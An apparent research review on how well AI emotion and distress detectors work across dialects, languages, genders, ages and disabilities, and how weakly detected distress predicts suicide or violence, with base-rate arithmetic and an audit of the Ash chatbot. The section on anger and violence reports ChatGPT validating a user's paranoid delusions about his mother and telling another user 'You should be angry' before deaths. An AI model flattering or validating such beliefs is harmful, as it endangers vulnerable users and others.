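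There seems to be no comparable test of how well detectors recognise emotion in the natural speech of African Americans. The closest evidence is about transcription. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) cites an audit in which five commercial speech recognisers made about 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. An assistant that infers emotion from a transcript would therefore start with a less accurate transcript for Black users, and could also misread their dialect.

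### Speech in another language

In *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, Halmai and Gosztolya (2026) trained one model on English and another on Taiwanese Mandarin, then tested both on Mandarin. They had about 100 hours of recordings in each language, mostly podcasts, and annotators had rated both collections under the same protocol.

On the test set, the Mandarin-trained model had a concordance correlation coefficient of 0.55 for arousal but only 0.27 for valence. On a separate development set, the unadapted English model scored roughly 0.05 to 0.1 lower than the Mandarin-trained model on both scales. The drop from using the English model was therefore smaller than the gap between the Mandarin-trained model's arousal and valence scores.

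Poor performance at estimating valence is a serious problem for safety interventions, because a system that estimates only arousal may detect that a speaker is agitated but cannot distinguish panic from excitement.

Valence can be easier to predict than this, since the organisers' baseline for the Interspeech contest reached 0.62 on English podcasts, though the two scores aren't directly comparable because the clips and models differ. Halmai and Gosztolya suspect the cause is their speech encoder, which was pre-trained mostly on English. If so, the main problem would be a shortage of non-English training data, which would fit the evidence that valence depends more on words than arousal does. The Mandarin labels may also be noisier, because three to five people rated each clip, compared with at least five for English. The study covers only two languages and one encoder, so it can't establish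 the cause.

### Text in many languages

Performance on text varies far more between languages. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which teams identified emotions in short texts. In one track, which covered 28 languages, teams could train on labelled texts in the test language. In another, they could train only on other languages. The table gives the best macro-F1 in each track for five languages, including those with the highest and lowest scores.

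| Language | With training data in the language | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.926 | 0.919 |
| English | 0.823 | 0.797 |
| Yoruba | 0.461 | 0.360 |
| Swahili | 0.386 | 0.381 |
| Emakhuwa | 0.325 | 0.210 |

Some of this spread comes from the texts. For the Hindi dataset in *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025), annotators made up emotional sentences on set topics, and close to 80% of the test sentences have only one label. For Yoruba, the researchers used news, which is often less emotional.

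Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, allows a better comparison because its texts are checked translations of the Mozambican Portuguese ones, so the content is the same. The best system scored 0.548 in Portuguese and 0.325 in Emakhuwa. Most of the difference is probably because the models handle Emakhuwa less well, although translation may have made some emotions less clear. This is good evidence that scarce data alone can greatly reduce accuracy.

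General-purpose language models showed a similar pattern. Given eight examples, Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.80 in Hindi, 0.56 in English and 0.20 in Emakhuwa. Models usually did better when the instructions were in English, even if the text to label was in another language. Newer models are probably better at the poorly served languages, but the languages may well rank in a similar order.

The labels are also less dependable in some languages. The English dataset had 122 annotators, but 12 of the other languages had only three each, so if all three misread a text in the same way, its label could be wrong. As in most text datasets, the labels record the emotion that annotators perceived. Muhammad and colleagues warn against using systems built on the data for critical decisions, such as those in health care, without expert supervision.

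### Gender

Several studies have found that speech emotion models tend to work better for women than for men. In *EMO-Debias*, Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) tested how much of such a gap can come from having less training data from one gender. They trained the same kind of model on podcast clips with equal numbers of men and women, then on increasingly unequal sets, up to a ratio of 40 to 1. In the unequal sets, most clips of some emotions, such as anger and happiness, came from men, while most clips of others, such as fear and sadness, came from women.

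The researchers measured the gap between men and women as the root mean square of the differences for each emotion. With equal numbers of men and women, the gap was 0.08 in sensitivity and 0.05 in the false-alarm rate. At a ratio of 40 to 1, the gaps were 0.21 and 0.17. Macro-F1 barely changed (0.41 and 0.42), so a developer who checked only that average would not have noticed the wider gaps.

The gap that remained with equal numbers must have another cause. Men and women may express some emotions differently, or annotators may read them differently, and this experiment cannot separate those explanations. The 40-to-1 imbalance was also artificial and more extreme than in most real collections.

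Lin and colleagues then tried 13 ways to reduce the gaps at a ratio of 20 to 1. The table shows how four of them did on the podcast clips.

| Method | Macro-F1 | Gap in sensitivity | Gap in false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Reweighting | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Group-adjusted training | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Adversarial training | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Low-variance regularisation | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

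Reweighting, which gives more weight to clips from the scarcer gender, reduced the gaps to about the level found with equal numbers from each gender, but macro-F1 fell from 0.43 to 0.37. The share of correct yes-or-no decisions across all labels rose slightly, from 0.72 to 0.75, so performance probably fell mostly on the rare emotions, which include fear. On acted speech, however, reweighting reduced the sensitivity gap from 0.28 to 0.17 with no loss in macro-F1.

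Group-adjusted training concentrates on the group on which the model performs worst, and achieved a smaller improvement with little downside. Adversarial training penalises the model if a second network can work out the speaker's gender from the model's internal representation. This made the model assign each emotion to men and women at more similar overall rates, but nearly tripled the gap in sensitivity. A system can therefore flag two groups equally often but less accurately for one of them.

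Low-variance regularisation trains the model to represent clips of the same emotion more similarly. It had the smallest false-alarm gap of the methods that need no gender labels, but that gap was still about twice as large as with reweighting.

### Age

The most direct test of age differences is a small study, *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (Borre, Wold and colleagues, 2025), with 12 Danish teenagers and 12 adults aged 55 to 82. Each participant said "It is time to get ready" in a happy, sad, angry and calm voice, in both Danish and English. A model trained on English podcasts estimated valence and arousal, and the researchers measured how far each estimate was from the target for the intended emotion.

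The age groups did not differ significantly in either language. But with 12 people per group, a study can reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.1 standard deviations. The largest gap was for sadness in Danish, where the average error was 0.29 for teenagers and 0.37 for older adults. That gap is about 0.6 standard deviations, and a study this size would miss a true difference that large about two-thirds of the time.

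Similar results across groups may also mean that the model did poorly for everyone. Its average errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.59, while always guessing the neutral centre of the scales would have given errors of 0.5 to 0.63, based on the targets from the study's pilot. The participants were also performing emotions on request, and several said it felt forced.

Larger datasets often lack the speaker information needed to compare groups. *CO-VADA* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a debiasing method on three datasets but could measure gaps by age and race on only one, which consists of recordings by 91 actors. The other two, including MSP-Podcast, recorded only the speaker's gender. There is therefore no good test of whether detectors of emotion in everyday speech work equally well across ages or races.

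### Accent

People with different accents usually say different things in recordings, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of accent. Shamsaie and Modarressi avoided this problem by synthesising the same 120 neutral sentences in 24 voices and ten styles. The voices varied in apparent gender, age and accent, and the styles included sad, fearful and whispered.

One study examined ten speech encoders. The more an encoder mixed information about the speaker with information about the words, the larger the disparities between voices tended to be (a correlation of 0.93). Adding a component that separated the two kinds of information roughly halved the measured gaps. However, one synthesiser produced all the voices, and real accents may affect models differently.

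Tests with real voices have so far been more reassuring, though they did not measure emotion recognition. In *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) used their RedVox benchmark to compare how eight speech models responded to harmful requests from native and non-native English speakers. For five of the models, the difference was negligible or not statistically significant. The largest difference was in GPT Realtime 2, which more often gave non-native speakers harmless answers that did not address the request, probably because it misunderstood them. The sample was small, so the study could have missed moderate differences. A model can also understand an accented request but misjudge the speaker's tone.

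### Autism and speech disorders

Autistic people's prosody often differs from that of other people, especially in pitch, according to *Classification of Autistic and Non-Autistic Children's Speech* (2026). It also varies widely among autistic people. Because emotion detectors rely partly on pitch, they could mistake an autistic speaker's normal voice for distress, or miss distress that sounds unlike their training examples. The study trained models to identify autism, so it does not measure how often either error occurs.

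*Sensing technologies and machine learning methods for emotion recognition in autism* (2024) cites several studies on detecting emotion in autistic children's speech. However, no study seems to have compared the same detector's false alarms and misses for autistic and non-autistic speakers, using the speakers' own reports as the standard.

For speech disorders, too, the available evidence is about steps that come before emotion labelling. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) reports that software for detecting speech can mistake the pauses of people who stutter for silence, and that transcription systems over-correct their repetitions. Voice assistants also interrupt people with dementia, who may pause mid-sentence to plan the rest. If a user says "I'm" and then struggles to continue, the system may process the utterance before the user has said the important word. Nobody appears to have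 measured how much these failures affect emotion labels.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Suppose developers solved all these problems and built a detector that, in every group, flags 80% of distressed users and 10% of other users. In a group of 1,000 users where 10% are distressed, it would flag 80 distressed users and 90 others, so 47% of its flags would be correct. In a group of 1,000 where 2% are distressed, it would flag 16 distressed users and 98 others, so only 14% of its flags would be correct.

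If the detector reported a 47% probability of distress with every flag, it would be calibrated for the first group but greatly overstate the risk in the second. The developers could correct this by having it report 14% for the second group. But if the product then intervened whenever the probability exceeded 30%, it would flag the same people as before in the first group and nobody in the second. The detector would be calibrated for both groups, but its error rates would differ greatly between them.

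Shamsaie and Modarressi credit the general result to Kleinberg and colleagues and to Chouldechova, who proved that calibration and equal error rates are incompatible when base rates differ. A short derivation shows why for a detector that outputs probabilities. Let *a* be the average probability it gives to distressed users and *b* the average it gives to everyone else. Here, equal error rates mean that *a* and *b* are the same in every group. If a share *p* of a group is distressed, calibration requires the group's average probability to equal *p*:

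*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* = *p*, so *p* = *b* / (1 − *a* + *b*).

If *a* and *b* are the same in two groups, *p* must be the same too, unless the detector is perfect. A perfect detector has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and the first equation then holds for any *p*.

Developers therefore must decide which property matters more for each intervention. If a flag leads to a message to a parent, it should be equally trustworthy for every family, which favours calibration. If the flag only displays a helpline, finding the same share of distressed users in every group is probably more important.

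Developers also have to estimate base rates from labels, which may be biased. If annotators see too much anger in African American English, anger will appear more common among its speakers than it is. A model calibrated to those labels would pass a calibration test while overstating anger in that group.

### Remedies

A small amount of local training data can help. When Halmai and Gosztolya trained their English model further on just 10 hours of Mandarin, it matched the arousal score of the model trained on 100 hours of Mandarin alone. Matching the valence score took 20 hours, but that score was still weak, at 0.27. In the SemEval contest, the best scores for Yoruba and Emakhuwa were much higher with local training data than without it. For Swahili they were almost the same, even though teams had about 3,300 Swahili training texts. This comparison is rough because different teams entered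 the two tracks.

New data also need annotators who understand the group. Dorn and colleagues recommend recruiting them from the community that wrote the texts. More varied text alone may not be enough. The same researchers tested Latimer, a version of GPT-4o mini whose developers had fine-tuned it on sources such as oral histories and folk tales. Its false-alarm rate for anger was still 2.6 times as high on dialect-heavy tweets as on tweets with less dialect, compared with 2.8 times for the original GPT-4o mini.

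A separate threshold for each group would solve the problem for group B in the earlier example, but not for group C. It would also require knowing each user's group. Asking users about their race or disability before they can talk to a chatbot would be intrusive, and guessing from their voices would add another unreliable inference. Even a correct group threshold would work badly for some members, such as someone in group B who normally speaks quietly.

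Debiasing during training avoids this difficulty, because the finished model can be used without knowing the user's group. Most of the stronger methods still need group labels for the training data, but Tsai and colleagues' method does not. It takes clips that a partly trained model labels confidently, converts them into the voices of speakers who are harder for that model to classify, and trains a new model on both the original and converted clips. On acted speech, this gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness among the methods they compared. But voice conversion preserves the original speaker's way of expressing the emotion, so the new model cannot learn from the converted clips that another group expresses it differently.

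With a personal baseline, the system subtracts a user's usual score from the current one. This would remove the extra half point in group B without anyone needing to know who belongs to it. It could also help autistic users whose normal pitch is unusual. *Beyond Accuracy* found losses with unfamiliar speakers, which hint that baselines would help, but the audit did not test them.

Comparing users with their own baselines can also fail. A new user has no history, and a cold or a different microphone can make a familiar voice sound unusual. The most serious problem is that a baseline can hide long-lasting distress. If someone has been depressed since they first used the product, their baseline includes the depression, and the system will treat it as normal.

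## Does detected distress predict danger?

Even if a detector always identified what a user felt, developers would still have to work out who was in danger, because distress and danger often occur separately.

| | In danger | Not in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed | A man sobs that he can't go on and has the means to kill himself beside him | A woman cries while asking for help with her father's eulogy |
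| Calm | A woman who has decided to end her life asks, in an even tone, how to transfer her dog's registration to her sister | A student asks for a revision timetable |

A perfect emotion detector would correctly identify which users are distressed, but a safety intervention depends on which users are in danger. "Calm" here means not distressed, so it includes OpenAI's example of the cheerful, sleepless user who feels invincible.

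How much the row reveals about the column depends on how common distress is and how far it raises the risk. If a share *d* of users are distressed, and they are *R* times as likely as other users to come to serious harm, a perfect detector of distress would flag this share of the users in danger:

sensitivity = *dR* / (*dR* + 1 − *d*).

If a tenth of users are distressed and distress triples the risk, the detector flags only 25% of those in danger. It would flag half of them only if distress multiplied the risk by nine.

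### Depression and hopelessness

In *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors*, Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues (2017) pooled 365 studies from 50 years of research, with 3,428 estimates of how well a risk factor predicted later suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome, and it had not improved over the 50 years.

In a plain-language summary, Franklin and Ribeiro say that random guessing is 50% accurate and that the best known risk factors are not much more than 60% accurate. These percentages make sense only if cases and non-cases are equally common.

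The most relevant evidence for emotion inference comes from *Depression and hopelessness as risk factors for suicide ideation, attempts and death* (Ribeiro, Huang and colleagues, 2018), which pooled 166 studies. An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome among people with a risk factor divided by the odds among people without it, and for rare outcomes it is almost the same as *R*. Depressive symptoms had an odds ratio of 1.57 for later suicidal thoughts and 1.30 for attempts, and did not significantly predict death. Hopelessness was associated with roughly double the odds of all three. The researchers also found signs of publication bias, so the true effects are probably smaller.

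About 13 in 100,000 people in the United States die by suicide each year. Suppose a tenth of the population feels hopeless, and hopelessness doubles the risk. A perfect detector of hopelessness would flag that tenth, which would include only 18% of the people who die by suicide that year. About one in 4,300 of the people it flagged would die by suicide within the year.

These studies may underestimate how strongly emotion predicts harm in the short term. They followed people for about nine years on average, usually treated mood as a fixed trait, and almost never examined how changes in mood affect risk. Despair that peaks on one night could greatly raise the risk that night but barely affect a nine-year average. A chatbot has to judge risk over the next few hours or days, and there is little evidence about how well emotion predicts harm over that period.

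### Algorithms that combine many factors

Franklin and Ribeiro hoped that machine learning would do better by combining hundreds of weak factors, and cited a study with about 90% accuracy. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) included that study among the 53 they reviewed in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*. Of the patients in that study, 63% had attempted suicide, far more than in any ordinary population. At the threshold used in the review, the algorithm identified 98% of these patients but also wrongly flagged 42% of the others.

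The table shows the review's pooled results. Cohort studies follow a whole group of people, while case-control studies compare people already known to have self-harmed with a selected comparison group, a design that tends to exaggerate accuracy.

| Outcome | Type of study | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Cohort | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Hospital-treated self-harm | Cohort | 46% | 95% | 17% |
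| Hospital-treated self-harm | Case-control | 82% | 91% | 16% |

The precision figures assume that 0.7% of people die by suicide and 2.1% harm themselves each year. These rates come from the cohort studies, many of which followed patients. For suicide in the general population, precision would be 0.1% at best. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are no better than older questionnaires and too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who receives treatment. They judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

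*Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* reports an AUC of 0.84 for suicide attempts, which seems more favourable. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen case receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two reviews are broadly compatible. The self-harm algorithms in Spittal and colleagues' cohort studies had an AUC of 0.80, and five in six of their flags were still wrong because self-harm is rare.

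Weak prediction may justify some actions. In a simulation that Spittal and colleagues discuss, a programme of follow-up contact could be cost-effective if the test that selected people for it had a sensitivity of only 17% and a specificity of 95%. They reply that such a test would leave most of the people at risk without help.

The algorithms mainly used health records, insurance claims and official registers. A system that reads conversations could do better, because a conversation may contain far more specific and recent information, such as a plan for tonight. Showing that it does better in practice would require separate evidence.

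### People who deny suicidal thoughts

Users in danger may also conceal it, even when someone asks them directly. *How Common is Recent Denial of Suicidal Ideation* (Obegi, 2021) reviewed 22 papers and found that about half of the people who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in the preceding week or month, as had about 30% of those who attempted it. *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide* (Hayward, Johnston et al., 2025) cites a study of psychiatric inpatients in which almost 80% of those who died by suicide had denied such thoughts in their last recorded communication.

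These figures show that a safeguard that acts only on explicit disclosure will miss many people. They do not mean that a denial is a sign of danger, because they describe only people who later died by suicide or attempted it. The great majority of people who say they are not suicidal will do neither.

Written records can also lack any mention of suicidality before a suicide. *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions*, a Swedish study of people who died by suicide, found that only 24% had any mention of suicidality in their hospital records for physical illness from the last two years of life. Some of the others may have had suicidal thoughts that nobody asked about.

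People may disclose suicidal thoughts more readily to software than to a person. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021) describes a study in which nearly 60% of those who reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Obegi told the magazine that patients fear shame, stigma and being sent to hospital. A chatbot might receive disclosures that a doctor would not, but users who know it can alert someone may have similar fears.

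### Statements, plans and access to means

What people say about suicide predicts it better than their mood does. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies covering 4.7 million people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide. The table combines its results with those of Ribeiro and colleagues.

| Evidence about the person | Odds ratio for later suicide |
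|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms | No significant effect |
| Diagnosis of major depression | 1.50 |
| Hopelessness | 1.98 |
| Suicidal thoughts, level of intent unspecified | 3.2 |
| Suicide plans or threats | 8.51 |

The comparison is rough because the two reviews cover different studies, and the figure for plans comes from only four studies. *Methods and associations of suicidality in Kenyan high school students* found a similar pattern: 67% of the students who had made a suicide plan had also attempted suicide, compared with 32% of those who had suicidal thoughts but no plan. The survey asked about plans and attempts at the same time, so it cannot show that the plans came first.

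*Risk and protective factors for suicidal ideation and suicide attempts*, a review of studies of Chinese university students, finds that earlier suicidal thoughts predict later ones with an odds ratio of 3.38, compared with 1.87 for depressive symptoms. But the first estimate is so uncertain that its plausible range includes 1.87.

Even suicidal thoughts predict suicide poorly. In McHugh and colleagues' review, such thoughts had a sensitivity of 41% and a specificity of 86% for later suicide. Outside psychiatric settings, which are closer to a chatbot's user base, the sensitivity was 22% and the specificity 96%. Only 0.3% of the people with suicidal thoughts in those settings died by suicide during follow-up. *Occurrence and characteristics of suicidal ideation in psychiatrically healthy individuals* cites a survey in which 4.3% of the US population reported suicidal thoughts in 2019, more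 than 300 times the share of people who die by suicide in a year.

Hayward and colleagues observed the same pattern in a Scottish psychiatric service. They surveyed 326 emergency patients, and 76.4% had suicidal thoughts. Of all 3,045 people the service assessed or considered for treatment during the study, two died by suicide in the episode of care that followed. Two deaths are too few for a precise estimate, and the care may have prevented others. Treatment can make a warning sign appear less predictive than it would be if nobody acted on it.

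Talk of suicide also varies between groups in ways that do not match the risk. Hayward and colleagues cite a 2021 US survey in which 6% of people aged 18 to 25 had seriously considered suicide in the past year, compared with 1.6% of those aged 65 and over. Yet the suicide rate was 40 per 100,000 among white men aged 75 and over, and 17.5 among young men. A detector of suicidal talk would therefore probably work worse for older men, even if it interpreted every message correctly.

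Knowing that someone in crisis has the means of suicide within reach is useful because a friend may be able to remove them, whereas knowing that the person feels hopeless does not by itself suggest what to do. Spittal and colleagues list access to means among the factors that clinicians can help to change, along with relationship problems, substance use and mood, but they do not estimate how well it predicts suicide.

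These studies tested whether suicidal thoughts or plans predicted suicide over months or years, not how well an explicit statement such as "I'm going to do it tonight" predicts an attempt that night. Their weak long-term results are therefore no reason to ignore such a statement.

### Screening for depression by voice

Some companies have tried to detect depression directly from the voice. Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025) note in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* that most of the research has consisted of small pilot studies in controlled settings.

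One of the largest studies, Mazur and colleagues' *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool to Detect Depression* (2025), came from the company Kintsugi. It used at least 25 seconds of free speech from each of 14,898 adults in the United States and Canada to develop and test the company's software. Participants counted as depressed if they scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, a nine-item self-report questionnaire about symptoms of depression. Sensitivity was 71.3% and specificity 73.5%. If a tenth of callers were depressed by this standard, about 23% of the software's flags would be correct.

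Kintsugi also ran a trial comparing its software with the SCID-5, a structured diagnostic interview that a clinician conducts, because a questionnaire score is not a diagnosis. According to a copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah, the target was a sensitivity and specificity of at least 70% each, even at the lower end of the margin of error. The target counted only people for whom the software gave a result. In its presentation to an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Kintsugi described a tool that analyses 20 seconds of speech and prompts the clinician to explore further.

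Kintsugi never took this tool through the FDA's De Novo process, a route to market for new kinds of medical device. Its slides refer to a De Novo submission, but Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) reports that the company never filed one. After spending $30 million, Kintsugi announced that it was closing its commercial operations and releasing its models publicly.

No voice-based test for depression or suicide risk seems to have FDA authorisation. An FDA meeting summary cites aids for assessing ADHD and diagnosing autism as examples of authorised digital diagnostics, and lists delayed crisis detection among the risks of such devices. Moen (2026) reports in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* that the agency's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, none of them a generative AI product for a mental health condition.

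Whether a voice test appears to work can depend on the reference standard. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* applied an existing model to recordings of pregnant women. Its AUC was 0.645 (weak but better than chance) against one depression questionnaire and 0.510 (about chance) against another, for the same women and recordings. The first questionnaire concentrates on psychological symptoms, while the second also covers physical ones such as tiredness, which pregnancy can cause. A second model, trained on pregnant women, did no better than chance in any group.

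Even a perfect voice test for depression would be a weak predictor of danger. Ribeiro and colleagues found that a diagnosis of major depression has an odds ratio of 2.38 for a later suicide attempt and 1.50 for suicide. There seems to be no study of comparable size on whether suicide risk itself can be detected from the voice.

### Similar words, different states

Morrin and colleagues (2026) argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. Two users may write much the same thing when one is agitated and the other calm, or when only one would consider contrary evidence. Drawing on psychiatric practice, they add that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least, while patients whose thoughts are disorganised and detached from reality may pose no risk to anyone.

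They also argue that danger often develops gradually, so evaluators should examine the whole conversation. Many tests of chatbot safety grade one reply, or a conversation of about five turns, but harmful spirals can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. In one existing test, a user mentions losing their job and asks for a list of tall bridges. Either part could be innocent on its own, and neither needs to sound distressed. If the user mentioned the job on Monday and the bridges on Thursday, a system that read only Thursday's conversation would have no reason for concern.

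Morrin and colleagues propose measuring how users change as well as what they write. After a short conversation, researchers could ask users how certain they feel, whether they would consider counterevidence, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. They could then follow users' sleep and behaviour and, with consent, link transcripts to health records of hospital admissions and self-harm.

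This research programme is sensible, but it does not yet provide evidence that trajectories predict harm better than single messages. Spittal and colleagues found that algorithms using changing risk information appeared to be no better than traditional assessments, although the comparison is indirect because those algorithms did not use conversations. The two arguments are also in tension, because if people in different mental states can use similar words, a longer transcript may not distinguish them either. The proposal to ask users directly is therefore important.

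### Anger and violence

Anger also differs from danger to others. There seems to be no study of how well anger in a chatbot conversation predicts violence, and the available evidence consists of individual cases. Morrin and colleagues describe a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. At several points the chatbot appeared to validate his belief that she had poisoned him and was secretly monitoring him. The clearest warning sign in this account is his persistent belief that a particular person was a threat to him, and someone can describe such a belief without sounding angry.

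In another case, a man previously diagnosed with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder provoked police into killing him. ChatGPT had told him, "You should be angry." An emotion detector that monitored only the user would have missed the chatbot's part in this.

Researchers know about these cases because deaths followed, so the cases cannot show how often anger leads to violence. Anger is common and serious violence is rare, so even a perfect anger detector would flag mostly people who will not hurt anyone. Real detectors would also make errors, including the excess false alarms for anger that Dorn and colleagues found in African American English. A threat against a named person, with a plan and access to a weapon, would be a better reason to intervene than an angry tone.

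### Carrying warning signs into later conversations

OpenAI's safety summaries are temporary notes about earlier warning signs. They are meant to help connect signs that appear days apart, such as when a user mentions losing a job on Monday and asks about bridges on Thursday. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, which currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when the system should create a note, how much earlier context it should consider and for how long. The notes are separate from ChatGPT's general memory and are not meant for personalisation.

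OpenAI announced these notes in May 2026, along with training that helps the model use context within a single conversation. It then tested how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in difficult conversations written to resemble high-risk situations. The results across conversations are for GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time.

| Type of risk | Improvement within long conversations | Improvement across conversations |
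|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 39% |
| Harm to others | 16% | 52% |

OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so these percentages are hard to interpret. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 10% to 15% of test conversations, or from 60% to 90%. If OpenAI means percentage points, the rise could be from 40% to 90%.

The tests also measure the chatbot's replies rather than what happens to people. A safe reply to an invented user shows that the model recognised a pattern its developers had in mind, but not how often that pattern precedes harm among real users or whether the reply prevents harm. A note also cannot help with someone who has never revealed anything.

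The improvements don't show how often false alarms occur either. OpenAI found that users in everyday chats had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries, but everyday chats are an easy test. A harder test would involve a user who mentioned suicide during a bad week, has since recovered, and now asks about bridges for an engineering course.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality. The lower score matters because a false note can affect every relevant conversation until the system deletes it. An average of 4.34 could mean that most notes contain trivial slips, or that most are perfect and a few are badly wrong. A note can be highly relevant to safety and still be false, for example if it attributes a brother's suicidal message to the user.

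## False alarms, missed cases and where to set the threshold

A detector usually produces a score, and someone has to set the threshold above which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more people who are in danger but also flags more people who are not. The number of extra false alarms depends heavily on the base rate, which is very low for the dangers that most concern AI companies.

### Precision and the base rate

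Suppose a share *p* of users are true cases, and a detector has sensitivity *s* and specificity *q*. It correctly flags a share *sp* of all users and wrongly flags a share (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*). Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

precision = *sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)].

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The table applies the formula to 800 million users, assuming a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%.

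| Warning sign | True cases | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 1.2 million | 1.14 million | 8.0 million | 12% |
| Psychosis or mania | 560,000 | 532,000 | 8.0 million | 6% |
| Heightened attachment | 1.2 million | 1.14 million | 8.0 million | 12% |

About seven in eight flags for suicidal intent would be wrong. Catching every case would raise the share of correct flags only to 13%, because nearly all the errors are false alarms among the 99.85% of users who are not cases. For half the flags to be right, the detector would need a specificity of 99.86%, which means wrongly flagging no more than 1.14 million of those users.

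Precision also depends on what the detector classifies. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a detector with the same accuracy classified single messages, fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct.

OpenAI writes in a footnote that "we have to tolerate some false positives" to find a useful share of the true cases. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

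The assumed accuracy may be too high. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* describes a model for text-based crisis counselling that missed 38% of higher-risk cases and wrongly flagged 7.1% of the others. At a base rate of 0.15%, about 1% of its flags would be correct. That comparison is harsh, because everyone in the study was already texting a crisis service, and a manual check found real signs of higher risk in many of the supposed false alarms.

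Medical researchers have often set much lower targets. *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* (Fanshawe and Fazel, 2021) cites a review that used targets of 80% sensitivity and 50% specificity to assess suicide-prediction studies. A detector that only just met those targets would flag 400 million ChatGPT users a week.

### Errors in the prevalence estimates

OpenAI's prevalence figures themselves come from detectors that make mistakes. If a detector flags a share *F* of users, the true share is

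*p* = [*F* − (1 − *q*)] / [*s* − (1 − *q*)].

Suppose 0.15% is the share of users that OpenAI's system flagged. If the system had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99.9%, two-thirds of those flags would be false alarms, and the true share would be 0.05%, or about 420,000 people. If it instead made no false alarms but found only 60% of cases, the true share would be 0.25%, or 2 million people.

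In its post, OpenAI does not give the sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it corrected for errors. It warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the figures for such rare events. The figures therefore help show the scale of the problem, but they are too uncertain for a precise estimate of how many flags are wrong.

### The Ash audit

The most detailed evidence from a chatbot in real use comes from an audit of Ash by Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for its developer. They randomly selected 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research. An auditing model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Psychologists then read the conversations that this model had flagged but the app's own two-stage classifier had not.

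| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Positive runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Already detected by the app's classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed by clinicians | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, and chatbot gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 |

The classifier missed 80 confirmed conversations. It found at most 85% of the true cases among the flagged conversations, and that assumes all 456 of its detections were correct. But in 77 of the 80 it missed, the chatbot gave crisis resources without the classifier's help.

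The other three conversations concerned self-injury. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the session. In another, the chatbot persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no hotline. In the third, the chatbot calmed a user who wanted to cut themselves but did not repeat the crisis resources the user had received a week earlier.

The chatbot is a useful second safeguard because it can catch cases the classifier misses. It did so with the user who wrote in a private code of shapes and colours, in which black meant "intensely thinking of it" and red meant "about to do it".

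The researchers raised the auditing threshold in December because the September flags had produced more false alarms than clinicians could review. The share of reviewed conversations that clinicians confirmed then rose from 16% to 51%. The higher threshold probably led to few additional missed cases, since at least three of the four runs had flagged each of the three September conversations in which the user received no resources.

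This procedure cannot find cases that both the classifier and the auditing model missed. Stamatis and colleagues therefore called the reported miss rate a lower bound in an earlier version of their paper. In the later version, they added the random sample of 600 conversations. The auditing model flagged 11 of these, including all 6 true cases, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in all 6 true cases.

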